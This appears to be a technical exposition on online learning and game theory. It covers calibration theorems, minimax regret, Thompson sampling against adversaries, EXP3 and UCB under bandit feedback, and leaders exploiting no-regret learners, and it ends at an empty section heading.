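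Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* shows that if the data come from one of the distributions in a Bayesian mixture, a learner who acts on the mixture has a total loss within a bound that depends on the loss of a predictor who knows the true distribution. The assumption about the data rules out opponents like Nachbar's evil twin.

Randomizing in secret does not by itself guarantee low regret. If the learner says "rain" with probability equal to its forecast, it is right with probability 0.50 in odd rounds and 0.32 in even rounds, so its expected score is 4,100 points. Its regret is 900 points and grows in proportion to T, because a learning rate of 1 changes the weights too much after each day. Exponential weights over the two actions, at the tuned rate, has an expected score within 59 points of the best fixed action's 5,000.

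### Dawid's theorem

A weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote Philip Tetlock's findings on pundits who made ten-year predictions between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

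Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a Bayesian must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. The Bayesian has a prior over all possible sequences of weather and forecasts each day's chance of rain by conditioning on everything observed so far. The days to check can be selected by any rule that uses only information available before each day's weather, such as selecting days with a forecast near 30% or days after rain. If the rule selects infinitely many days, the Bayesian gives probability 1 to the following outcome: over the selected days, the difference between the share of rainy days and the average forecast converges to zero.

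The proof uses the fact that, in the Bayesian's own view, each day's error (1 if it rains or 0 if it doesn't, minus the forecast) has an expected value of zero given the past. Such errors cancel over time. For example, a Bayesian assigns a probability of at most about two in a billion to rain on 400 or more of the first 1,000 days for which it announces 30%.

Dawid considered the result destructive. If it does rain on 400 of those days, it seems sensible to treat future forecasts of 30% as 40%. But the Bayesian already knew its record when it announced each 30%, so changing the number would contradict its own probabilities. Dawid was reluctant to accept a theory that assigns probability zero to miscalibration, which happens to forecasters all the time. He proposed that people treat their own beliefs as they would a system for medical diagnosis, keeping them while they work and replacing them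 when they clearly fail, even though this breaks the Bayesian rules.

Joseph Kadane replied that coherence is a mild requirement, met even by someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. He did not find it unreasonable to expect to learn everything learnable in the infinitely far future, and noted that no finite record can contradict a claim about a limit. He also pointed out that no human could state the required prior, because it must specify a response to every possible future discovery. He defends the theorem's conclusion but gives a forecaster with a bad record little help in deciding when to abandon a prior.

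A forecaster with poor beliefs can also easily be calibrated. Dawid shows that the counting Bayesian is calibrated on any sequence in which the frequency of rain converges, even if the days are not independent. If rainy and dry days alternate, its forecasts approach 50% and it rains half the time. Checking only the days after rain reveals the error, because it never rains on those days.

### Weather that contradicts the forecast

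Dawid doubted that a Bayesian could be calibrated on every sequence, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. Oakes lets the true probability of rain depend on the forecast through a function that never equals the forecast. For example, the true probability could be 50 percentage points above any forecast up to 50%, and 1 − x for any higher forecast x. It then rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%. Whenever the forecaster repeats a forecast often enough, it is miscalibrated on those days.

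The even simpler opponent in the rain table makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The counting Bayesian then announces 1/2, 1/3, 2/4, 2/5, 3/6, 3/7 and so on. Over 10,000 days it announces 50% on 5,000 days, all of them dry, and less than 50% on the other 5,000, all of them rainy. Later on, the two kinds of forecast differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so anyone who rounded them to whole percentages would find this forecaster almost perfectly calibrated.

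Oakes's function must have a similar jump. A continuous function from probabilities to probabilities has a point where its output equals its input, and a forecaster who found that point could announce it and be right. Nature can therefore win only by reacting sharply to tiny differences in the forecast. A forecaster allowed to announce "between 49% and 51%" is right about both groups of days above. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) uses interval forecasts to avoid randomizing.

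Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, argues that sequences like these are typical in a topological sense. Suppose two players take turns extending a weather record by as many days as they like. The second player can always contradict the forecaster for long enough to push the average error beyond 25 percentage points, either on days with forecasts below 50% or on the others. Whatever the first player adds, this happens infinitely often, so the forecaster never becomes calibrated. In topology, a property that the second player can always force in this way counts as typical. Belot concludes that Bayesians must be certain they will become calibrated, even though they typically fail to. He sees this as a problem for people who think rationality requires such certainty, but sees no special problem for working statisticians.

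This sense of "typical" is a weak guide to real weather. By the same argument, the second player can alternately add long dry spells and long wet spells, so in a typical sequence the frequency of rain swings between almost 0 and almost 1 forever. Any Bayesian's prior assigns probability zero to the sequences on which that Bayesian is miscalibrated. The two results use different measures of the size of a set of sequences, and neither shows how often an actual forecaster will meet an opponent.

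### A forecaster who randomizes

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a randomized forecaster can be approximately calibrated on every sequence, even though an opponent can defeat any deterministic forecaster. In the example above, the forecaster could announce 49% or 51%, each with probability one half. An opponent who makes it rain on half the days can't concentrate the rain on days with a 49% forecast, because it doesn't know which number is coming. It therefore rains about half the time after each forecast, which is within about one percentage point of the number announced. If the opponent makes rain more frequent, the forecaster raises both numbers.

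Their 2011 survey gives a short proof that works against any opponent. The forecaster may announce only the probabilities 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1. If it knew nature's strategy, including any randomization, it could compute the probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed value, which would keep the calibration error small. By the minimax theorem, if a player in a finite zero-sum game can guarantee some payoff when it knows the opponent's mixed strategy, it can guarantee the same payoff without that knowledge by using a single mixed strategy of its own. So some randomized rule does as well without knowing nature's strategy.

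A common measure of total error takes the days on which each value p was announced, finds the difference between the number of rainy days and p times the number of days, and adds up the absolute differences over all p. Rounding contributes up to about T/k. Chance adds about √(T/k) for each of the k values, or √(Tk) in total. The two are equal when k is about T^(1/3), so the total error is about T^(2/3). Leaving constants aside, that is about 460 over 10,000 days, or 0.046 per day. Foster and Vohra's exponent of 2/3 remained the best known for more than two decades. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) lowered it to about 0.663, the first explicit value below 2/3. The improvement is mainly theoretical, since even over a trillion rounds it would reduce the error by only about 10% if the constants were equal.

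As with exponential weights, the draw must stay secret. Belot notes that randomizing makes no difference if nature sees the announced number first.

### What calibration is worth

Foster and Hart (2023) use the first two forecasters below to show that two calibrated forecasts of the same alternating weather can differ greatly in value. Foster and Vohra's survey adds a forecaster like the third, who is not calibrated but is more informative than the first.

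| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibrated | Average squared error | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | yes | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 100% | 0% | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | no | 0.01 | −0.11 |

Stricter checks catch more of these failures. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a randomized forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence for any countable list of checking rules, such as the list of all rules a computer could apply. This forecaster would detect alternation, because "days after rain" is on that list. But no forecaster can satisfy all possible checking rules. Fudenberg and Levine explain that this would require predicting as accurately as someone who knew the true process, whatever that process was.

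Because forecasters can pass such checks without knowing any meteorology, calibration has come to look doubtful as a test of expertise. Sandroni showed that the same problem affects any test that gives a verdict after a fixed number of rounds. If everyone who announces the true probabilities passes the test with, say, 95% probability, then some randomized forecaster who knows nothing also passes with 95% probability on every sequence. The proof again uses the minimax theorem, and keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a random choice among good tests is itself a good test. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) reads Foster and Vohra's theorem both as bad news for anyone who wants to distinguish experts from impostors and as showing that a forecaster can predict nature's long-run behavior without any assumptions about it.

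The second reading matters for a player who has to act. Unlike the fictitious player in matching pennies, a calibrated forecaster who best-responds to its forecasts wins about as often as it expects to. On the days when it says "rain", it has forecast at least a 50% chance of rain, so it rains on about half of those days or more, and saying "dry" on all of them instead would gain almost nothing. The same holds for the days when it says "dry". Its swap regret is therefore at most twice its total calibration error. The best response to each forecast is deterministic, but the forecast is random, so the opponent can't compute the action in advance.

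Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, study two players who each best-respond to calibrated forecasts of the other's moves. Over time, their joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. These are distributions over pairs of actions in which neither player, told only its own action, could gain by switching to another. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the two players' actions are independent. Unlike Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem, the result does not require either player's prior to contain the other's strategy.

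## Thompson sampling with a prior over the adversary

The minimax theorem implies that the smallest regret any rule can guarantee equals the expected regret of a Bayesian who faces the hardest prior. The theorem also gives a short proof that a randomized forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence.

### The hardest prior

Consider a game of one round with two actions, exactly one of which pays 1. The table shows the learner's regret.

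| | Action 1 pays | Action 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays action 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Learner plays action 2 | 1 | 0 |

A learner who tosses a fair coin has an expected regret of 1/2 in either column. Under a prior that gives each column a probability of 1/2, every learner has an expected regret of 1/2. The lowest expected regret a learner can guarantee therefore equals the lowest expected regret achievable under the hardest prior.

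A longer game has a larger table. With two actions, two rounds and payoffs of 0 or 1, there are 16 payoff sequences and 32 deterministic rules, because a rule names a first action and then a second action for each of the four results it may see. A randomized rule is a mixture of rows, and a prior is a mixture of columns. Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers every such table, and Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, use it to write

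$$\min_{A}\max_{y} R_T(A,y) = \max_{D}\min_{A} R_T(A,D),$$

where A is a randomized rule, y a payoff sequence and D a prior over sequences. The left side is the minimax regret. On the right side, a Bayesian who knows D minimizes its expected regret, which is the same as maximizing its expected payoff, since the learner can't change what the best action earns. The prior D makes the Bayesian's task as hard as possible.

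Gravin and colleagues prove that the hardest prior can always be balanced, meaning that in every round all actions have the same expected payoff, whatever has happened before. Every rule then earns the same on average, and its expected regret is the expected difference between the highest and the average of the actions' total payoffs at the end of the game.

This difference grows in expectation only after ties. If one action leads outright, its expected payoff in the next round equals the average action's, so the expected difference stays the same. If two actions tie for the lead, the highest total rises when either of them pays. Suppose there are two actions, and each pays 1 or 0 by its own fair coin toss. After a tie, the highest total rises by 1 with probability 3/4, while the average rises by 1/2 in expectation, so each tie adds 1/4 to the expected difference. Over 10,000 rounds, an average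 of about 113 rounds begin with a tie, which gives an expected regret of about 28.

Under Thomas Cover's prior, a single coin toss each round decides which of the two actions pays 1 and which pays 0. Ties are rarer than with independent fair coins, at about 80, but the highest total always rises in the round after a tie, so each tie adds 1/2 to the expected regret. The expected regret is √(T/2π), or about 40. This is Cover's minimax regret, so independent fair coins are a hard prior but not the hardest one.

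### Why a Bayes-optimal rule can still fail

Under either of these priors, every rule is Bayes-optimal, with expected regret of 28 under independent coins and 40 under Cover's prior. Follow-the-leader is therefore Bayes-optimal, but its regret on the alternating sequence is 5,000. Always playing action 1 is also Bayes-optimal, but its regret is 10,000 if action 2 gives a reward in every round and action 1 never does.

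The minimax theorem allows this because it only equates two values. It implies that some rule has a regret of at most 40 on every sequence, and that no rule does better than 40 against Cover's prior, but a rule with a regret of 40 against the prior can still do worse on some sequences. In matching pennies, "always heads" wins half the rounds against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, but an opponent who notices the habit can win them all. Gravin and colleagues similarly note that a balanced adversary gives every algorithm the same regret, but an unsafe algorithm has a higher regret against some other adversary, which need not be balanced.

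A Bayesian who only maximizes expected payoff has no reason to prefer the safe rule, since all rules tie. But the prior is also the worst case for the safe rule, so the rule and the prior are best responses to each other, as in a Nash equilibrium.

### Playing an action as often as it would finish first

For two and three actions, Gravin and colleagues found that the safe rule is a form of Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between medical treatments. The learner plays each action with the probability, under its current beliefs, that the action will have the highest total when the game ends. Under Cover's prior, past payoffs don't help predict which action will do best in the next round, but they help a lot in predicting which will have the highest final total.

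The learner can carry out the rule by simulation. In each round, it starts from the real totals so far, tosses a new coin for each remaining round to decide which action gets the reward, and plays the action that finishes with the higher total. For a game of 10,000 rounds, the normal approximation gives these probabilities, compared with those of exponential weights at its tuned rate of 0.0235.

| Rounds left | Lead | Optimal rule plays the leader | Exponential weights plays the leader |
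|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 | 56% | 56% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 76% | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 92% | 91% |
| 100 | 10 | 84% | 56% |
| 100 | 50 | over 99.9% | 76% |

Halfway through the game, the optimal rule and exponential weights almost agree. Near the end, the optimal rule commits to the leading action because the other action has few rounds left to catch up, while exponential weights treats a lead of 10 the same way throughout the game.

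The optimal rule has a regret of about 40 on every sequence in which exactly one action earns a reward each round, and less if the actions sometimes earn the same reward. On the alternating sequence, exponential weights does slightly better, with a regret of about 30. But Gravin and colleagues show that the optimal rule is unique, and that it isn't a version of exponential weights or a mixture of versions. Exponential weights must therefore have a regret above the minimax value on some other sequence.

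Their result for three actions concerns a game that ends after each round with probability δ, so that the learner never knows which round is the last. With δ = 1/10,000, the game lasts 10,000 rounds on average. Let ξ be approximately 1 − √(2δ), or 0.986 here. If the second action trails the first by d₁₂, and the third trails them by d₁₃ and d₂₃, the optimal probabilities are

$$p_1 = 1-\frac{\xi^{d_{12}}}{2}-\frac{\xi^{d_{13}+d_{23}}}{6},\quad p_2 = \frac{\xi^{d_{12}}}{2}-\frac{\xi^{d_{13}+d_{23}}}{6},\quad p_3 = \frac{\xi^{d_{13}+d_{23}}}{3}.$$

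If the totals are 50, 30 and 0, the learner plays the three actions with probabilities of 57%, 32% and 11%. The hardest opponent tosses a coin and rewards either the leader or both of the other actions, except that when all three are level it picks one at random. This keeps the actions balanced while producing as many ties for the lead as possible. The optimal regret is about 47 points, compared with 35 for two actions in the same kind of game.

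With four or more actions, the hardest opponent no longer has a simple description, because its choice can depend on the exact totals. An exact calculation needs a table of roughly T^K entries, or 10^16 for four actions and 10,000 rounds. Gravin and colleagues conjecture that a simple "comb" opponent is nearly the hardest in long games. It ranks the actions by total and tosses a coin to decide whether the odd-ranked or the even-ranked ones receive the reward. For four actions it forces a regret of about 56. *New Potential-Based Bounds for the Geometric-Stopping Version of Prediction with Expert Advice* (Kobzar, Kohn and Wang, 2019) later gave explicit upper and lower bounds for any number of actions. These appear to be the first such lower bounds for games with a random end.

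### A simpler prior over future payoffs

In *Relax and Randomize*, Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan describe the minimax rule as weighing the present round together with the worst possible future. The value of that future is usually too hard to compute, so they replace it with an upper bound that is easier to work with. If the learner can always choose probabilities that keep the bound valid after the next round, its total regret is at most the bound's starting value. One such bound gives exponential weights, with a learning rate that the learner recomputes every round from the payoffs and the number of rounds left. Another gives a "random playout", in which the learner draws one random future and acts on it. The paper shows that follow-the-perturbed-leader is an example.

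Terenin and Negrea (2025), in *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning*, interpret the random future in Bayesian terms. The learner has a prior over the payoffs that the adversary will choose, not over which action is best. In each round it draws all the remaining payoffs from this prior, adds them to each action's actual payoffs so far, and plays the action with the highest total.

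For a finite number of actions, the prior consists of independent normal draws with a mean of 0. On the scale from 0 to 1, measured from the midpoint 1/2, each draw has a standard deviation of about 0.71. Because a sum of normal draws is itself normal, the learner can add one random number to each action's total instead of drawing the remaining rounds one by one. The standard deviation of that number is 71 with 10,000 rounds left, 50 with 5,000 left and 7 with 100 left. This is follow-the-perturbed-leader with noise that shrinks as the end approaches. Earlier analyses of the perturbed leader excluded such noise because they required a learning rate that never rises.

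### Expected regret and excess regret

Terenin and Negrea split the learner's regret into the regret it expected under its prior and the excess that arises because the real adversary doesn't match the prior.

To see how the split works, subtract 1/2 from every payoff, which leaves regret unchanged. Let F_t be the learner's forecast, after round t, of the best action's final total. The learner makes this forecast by filling the remaining rounds with draws from its prior. Before the game, F_0 is the regret that it expects, since under this prior any rule earns 0 on average. After the last round nothing remains to simulate, so F_T is the real total of the best action. If m_t is the learner's expected payoff in round t, then

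$$R_T = F_T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t = F_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(F_t - F_{t-1} - m_t\right).$$

The sum is the excess regret, which stays small if the learner earns about as much in each round as its forecast rises. Thompson sampling does this because it plays each action with the probability that the action finishes first. Adding a small amount to one action's total raises the final best total only if that action finishes first, so the forecast rises in proportion to the same probability.

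Suppose that one of two actions leads by 50 with 5,000 rounds left. The learner plays the leading action with probability 76%. If that action now has payoff 1 and the other has payoff 0, the forecast rises by about 0.26, and the learner's expected payoff, measured from 1/2, is 0.76 × 0.5 − 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.26. If the payoffs are reversed, both figures are −0.26. The excess, which is the change in the forecast minus the learner's expected payoff, is almost zero in both cases. With follow-the-leader on the alternating sequence, the forecast hardly moves but the learner's payoff, again measured from 1/2, is −1/2 in each round. The excess is therefore about half a point per round, and the total is 5,000.

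Because the forecast is a curve, the match isn't exact. Terenin and Negrea bound the total excess by the curvature, which measures how much one round's payoffs can change the learner's probabilities. For N actions with payoffs between −1 and 1, they bound regret by 4√(T ln N). Half of this covers the regret expected under the prior, and half covers the excess. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound becomes 2√(T ln N), which over 10,000 rounds is 167 points for two actions and 526 for 1,000. The corresponding bounds for exponential weights are 59 and 186. With two actions, however, the simulated lead varies as much as it does under Cover's prior, so the learner plays almost exactly like the optimal rule, and its actual worst-case regret should be close to 40.

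The same argument gives a bound half as large for ordinary perturbed-leader algorithms whose noise has the same distribution in every round, so the Bayesian version has no proven advantage when the number of actions is finite.

The learner's prior is also literally false, because normal draws can be arbitrarily large and their variance is twice the maximum possible for payoffs between −1 and 1. Kalai and Lehrer's players learn to predict each other because their beliefs contain a grain of truth, but this learner's guarantee holds even against opponents that its prior rules out. Terenin and Negrea look for an adversary that forces nearly the minimax regret on every learner, and use a convenient approximation of it as the prior, rather than trying to model the actual opponent accurately. They describe this as a way to turn lower bounds on regret into upper bounds.

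### Infinitely many actions

A prior over payoffs is most useful when there are too many actions to track separately. For example, a seller can choose any price between 0 and 1, and similar prices earn similar amounts. Terenin and Negrea use a Gaussian process as the prior, a probability distribution over curves whose draws have similar values at neighboring points. In each round the seller adds a random curve to the curve of past earnings and charges the price where the sum is highest. Existing software for Bayesian optimization performs similar steps.

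Their bound covers actions with d coordinates, each between 0 and 1. Payoffs must lie between −β and β and may change by at most λ per unit of distance. The regret is then at most about

$$83\,\beta\sqrt{T d\,\ln\!\left(1+\sqrt{d}\,\lambda/\beta\right)}.$$

If the seller's earnings lie between 0 and 1 and never change by more than the price does, the bound is about 4,300 points over 10,000 rounds, or 0.43 per round, which is nearly useless. Over a million rounds it falls to 0.043 per round. The bound matters because it grows only like √T and the algorithm needs no grid of prices. As far as Terenin and Negrea know, all earlier perturbed-leader methods for this problem use such a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. They expect that no algorithm can improve on the √T rate, but they only sketch the argument for the lower bound.

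### Exponential weights as a cautious Bayesian

Like the weighted majority vote, exponential weights matches a Bayesian who believes that one unknown action wins each round with a fixed probability q. If exactly one of two actions pays in each round, the algorithm plays each action with the Bayesian's probability that it is the better one when

$$\eta = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

At the tuned rate of 0.0235, q is 50.6%, so the algorithm is Thompson sampling for a Bayesian who thinks the better action wins only 50.6% of the time.

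A Bayesian who thinks the better action wins 60% of the time would have a learning rate of 0.405. Getting exponential weights from this belief requires multiplying each round's evidence by 0.058, so that 17 rounds count as one. Terenin and Negrea describe the learning rate as such a factor, which gives the data less weight than Bayes's rule would. The earlier method for mixing weather forecasters does not need this factor, because its learning rate is 1 under the log score.

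The tuned rate depends on how long the game lasts. For a million rounds, q is 50.06%. Whatever the length, the better action's expected lead at the end is about 1.2 times the standard deviation due to chance, so the learner treats the two actions as barely distinguishable over the whole game. The learning rate is a safeguard against the worst case, since no evidence about the actions could justify a belief that changes with the length of the game.

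Sampling can protect even a Bayesian with ordinary beliefs, if the Bayesian sees the payoffs of all actions. On the version of the alternating sequence in which exactly one action wins each round, the counting Bayesian earns nothing when it plays the action it thinks is better. If it instead draws a win rate at random from its beliefs and plays the action that rate favors, its regret over 10,000 rounds is about 39. If the same action wins every round, its regret with sampling is only 1.

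*Thompson Sampling for Adversarial Bit Prediction* (2019) notes that Thompson sampling with a Gaussian prior is equivalent to follow-the-perturbed-leader, and that earlier researchers used this equivalence to bound the algorithm's worst-case regret. The counting Bayesian's noise, measured on the totals, grows like √t because it reflects uncertainty about the past t rounds, while Terenin and Negrea's noise shrinks like √(T − t) because it reflects uncertainty about the remaining T − t rounds.

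### UCB and Thompson sampling under bandit feedback

Under bandit feedback, the upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, plays the action with the highest sum of average payoff and bonus:

$$\text{average payoff} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{2n}},$$

where n is the number of times it has tried the action and α is a constant above 2. Belmega and colleagues compare playing against an informed adversary to gambling in a rigged casino. If the adversary always gives 0 to the action UCB is about to take and 1 to the other, both averages stay at 0 and the learner alternates between the actions. It loses 5,000 points to the better action over 10,000 rounds, and nothing in its data indicates that the other action ever paid.

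Thompson sampling under bandit feedback usually starts from a uniform prior over each action's probability of giving a reward. In each round it draws a probability for each action from its current beliefs and plays the action with the highest draw. Its choices are random, so an opponent can't keep its reward at 0 in every round. But it assumes that these probabilities never change, and an opponent can exploit this by changing the rewards, even without seeing the learner's actions.

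| Rounds | Payoff of action 1 | Payoff of action 2 | Thompson sampling plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,000 | 0 | 0 | each action about 1,000 times |
| 2,001 to 3,000 | 1 | 0 | action 1 almost every time |
| 3,001 to 10,000 | 0 | 1 | action 1 every time |

In the last phase, the learner has seen action 2 fail about 1,000 times and never succeed. Action 1 now keeps failing too, but its success rate is still 11% at the end of the game, far above any rate that is plausible for action 2 under the learner's posterior. The probability of trying action 2 is below 10^−40 in every round. The learner earns about 1,000 points, while action 2 earns 7,000, so the regret is about 6,000. UCB with α = 3 gets stuck in the same way. Full feedback would prevent this, because the learner would see action 2 succeed and would switch soon after action 2's total overtook action 1's.

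### EXP3

EXP3 extends exponential weights to bandit feedback by running it on estimated payoffs. If the learner took action a with probability p(a) and saw a payoff of u(a), it sets

$$\hat u(a) = 1 - \frac{1-u(a)}{p(a)}$$

and estimates a payoff of 1 for every other action. The estimates are correct on average. For example, if an action pays 0.4 and the learner takes it with probability 0.1, the estimate is −5 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, which averages 0.4.

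These estimates have a much wider range than the real payoffs, so overreacting to noise costs more. In the proof for full feedback, the overreaction term was η/8 per round. Here the relevant quantity is the squared shortfall, (1 − u)²/p², weighted by the probability p that the learner gives the action. The action produces this value with probability p and 0 otherwise, so each action contributes at most 1 on average, and K actions contribute at most K. The resulting bound is

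$$R_T \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta K T}{2},$$

which is √(2KT ln K) at the best rate. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, it is 167 points. On the sequence in the last table, EXP3 therefore earns at least 6,833 points in expectation, compared with about 1,000 for Thompson sampling and UCB.

The number of actions matters much more than under full feedback. Ten actions raise the bound to 679, and 1,000 actions raise it above 10,000, the most any learner could lose. EXP3 also lacks UCB's advantage on easy data. If payoffs are independent draws and the better of two actions has a mean payoff 0.1 higher, the standard bound for UCB with α = 3 grows like 60 ln T, while EXP3's grows like √T. Over a million rounds, the bounds are about 830 for UCB and 1,670 for EXP3.

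This guarantee assumes an oblivious adversary. An adaptive one can respond to the learner's random draws, so which action turns out best may depend on those draws. Under full feedback, an adaptive adversary can't force more regret than an oblivious one, but Gravin and colleagues noted in 2014 that nobody knew whether this was also true under bandit feedback.

### Bayesian design for worst-case bandit bounds

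Minimax duality also gives guarantees under bandit feedback. Suppose that a Bayesian has a prior over entire payoff sequences, which may change over time in any way, and plays each action with its current probability of being the best one over the whole game. Each round has an expected regret r and gives the learner some information I about which action is best, where I is the expected reduction in its uncertainty. With K actions, r² is at most (K/2)·I. The learner can therefore have a large expected regret only in rounds that teach it a lot. The total information can't exceed ln K, which is the uncertainty of someone who thinks all K actions equally likely to be the best. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected regret over T rounds is at most

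$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}KT\ln K}.$$

For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 83 points under every prior. The minimax theorem then implies that some single rule keeps regret to at most 83 points on every payoff sequence, but the argument doesn't identify the rule. Thompson sampling is guaranteed to meet the bound only if the sequence is drawn from its own prior, and the uniform prior in the last example gave almost no probability to the sequence on which it failed.

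*Connections Between Mirror Descent, Thompson Sampling and the Information Ratio* (2019) shows how to derive usable algorithms from such proofs. It also improves the guarantees for bandit problems in which playing one action reveals the payoffs of some others. The researchers first proved these results with information-theoretic arguments and minimax duality, then found a unified analysis that also covers mirror descent, a family of efficient algorithms that includes exponential weights.

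Terenin and Negrea leave bandit feedback to future work, but they cite a 2023 method by Xu and Zeevi that covers it. Xu and Zeevi's learner computes a new belief about the payoffs in each round instead of keeping one prior for the whole game. It chooses the belief that would make its next decision hardest, as measured by the expected regret in that round minus a multiple of the information it expects to gain about the best action. The learner acts on this belief, observes one payoff and applies Bayes's rule. It keeps only the resulting probabilities of each action being best, and builds the next round's belief around them.

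The algorithm uses the belief to calculate its choices, but the belief need not describe the real payoffs. For K actions, the regret is on the order of √(KT ln K) on every sequence, as with EXP3. Terenin and Negrea note that under full feedback the method becomes a variant of exponential weights. In Xu and Zeevi's simulations with independent payoffs, their bandit algorithm did better than UCB and about as well as ordinary Thompson sampling. When the payoffs changed over time, it beat ordinary Thompson sampling and even versions of existing algorithms that restarted with advance knowledge of the changes.

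## A leader who steers a no-regret learner

A no-regret guarantee limits what an opponent can win in zero-sum games, but in other games an opponent can earn a lot from a learner that has no regret.

The natural benchmark for such an opponent is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can average by committing to one mixture of actions while the other player best-responds to it. The player who commits is called the leader, as in the Cournot experiment, and is unrelated to the leader in follow-the-leader. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a leader can get almost this much from any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The leader changes its mixture slightly so that the response it wants becomes the learner's only best response. Every other action then lowers the learner's expected payoff by a fixed amount,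 so a learner whose average regret vanishes can play those actions in only a vanishing share of rounds.

They also show that a leader can sometimes do much better by changing its mixture during the game.

### Half the game Up, half the game Down

In their example, the leader chooses Up or Down and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the learner's, with e = 0.1.

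| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader gains only when it plays Down against Right, but a learner who expects Down prefers Mid. If the leader commits to playing Down with probability q, the learner earns 2q − 1 from Mid and 0 from Right, so it plays Right only if q is at most 1/2. The leader's average payoff against Right, 4q − 2, is then at most 0. The leader always earns 0 against Left and loses 2 against Mid, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

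Now suppose the leader plays Up for 5,000 rounds and then Down for 5,000, against a learner who uses follow-the-leader. The table shows what each of the learner's actions would have earned so far.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner plays next | Leader's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | −5,000 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 5,500 | 0 | −4,500 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 7,500 | −2,000 | −2,500 | 0 | Right | 4,000 |
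| 10,000 | −4,500 | 0 | 0 | | 9,000 |

During the first half, Left builds a small lead over Right, and Mid falls far behind. When the leader switches to Down, Left loses its lead within 500 rounds. Mid is the best response to Down, but it needs the whole second half to make up its losses, so the learner plays Right for 4,500 rounds. The leader averages 0.9 per round, and ties change the total by only a point or two. As e shrinks, Left loses its lead sooner and the leader's average approaches 1.

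The learner earns 500 points in the first half, loses them in the next 500 rounds and earns nothing after that. Its total is 0. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0, so it has no regret.

Randomizing hardly changes the result. With three actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the tuned learning rate of exponential weights is about 0.0148 for 10,000 rounds. If the leader follows the same plan, its expected total is about 7,850 points, and the learner's regret is about 28, well below its guaranteed limit of 148. Over a million rounds, with e = 0.03, the leader averages about 0.94 per round. Randomizing protects the learner in matching pennies because the opponent has to guess its next move, but here the leader fixes its whole plan before the game and never needs to know which action the learner will draw.

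### Mean-based learners

The plan works against a whole class of algorithms, called mean-based learners. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) defines a learner as mean-based if it rarely plays an action whose past average is clearly below the best. More precisely, whenever an action's total payoff so far trails another's by more than γT, the learner plays it with probability at most γ, where T is the number of rounds and γ goes to zero as T grows.

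Exponential weights fits this definition because the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the gap between their totals. An action that trails another by G points is played with probability at most e^(−ηG). In the example, an action 250 points behind after any round is played with probability at most 2.5%, so γ is 0.025. Over a million rounds, the tuned learning rate η is a tenth as large but the gaps can be a hundred times as large, so γ falls to about 0.004. The follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithm and suitable versions of EXP3 are also mean-based.

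Being mean-based doesn't guarantee low regret. Follow-the-leader is mean-based and loses every round after the first on the alternating sequence. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-Based Algorithms*, point out that the definition doesn't restrict the learner when totals are close, so a rule can satisfy it and still choose badly in every such round. They also prove that a version of EXP3 with extra exploration is both mean-based and no-regret. Under bandit feedback, however, the threshold at which a learner reliably recognizes a worse average can't shrink faster than order 1/√t after t rounds.

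To plan against a mean-based learner, the leader only needs to track the learner's totals. Deng and colleagues treat the totals as a point that starts at the origin and moves in a direction set by the leader's current mixture. Each of the learner's actions has a region where its total is highest. The leader looks for the path with the highest average payoff. Within one region, it can replace several mixtures with their average without lowering its payoff, so only the points where the path crosses a boundary matter. In the example, the path runs through Left's region, crosses into Right's region and ends on the boundary with Mid's. Deng and colleagues conjecture that the best path either needs no more steps than the learner has actions or repeats itself, possibly on a growing scale. They leave open how to compute the best path.

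*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) gives a simpler limit on what any plan can earn. A linear program finds the joint distribution of the two players' actions that is best for the leader among those under which the learner has no regret. No leader can average more than this distribution gives against any no-regret learner, and some no-regret learner lets the leader reach that average. In the example, the leader does best if the learner always answers Up with Left and Down with Right. The learner has no regret as long as the leader plays Down in at most 52.4% of rounds, so the limit is about 1.05 points per round. The leader's simple plan already earns 0.9 against follow-the-leader.

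### Games in which steering fails

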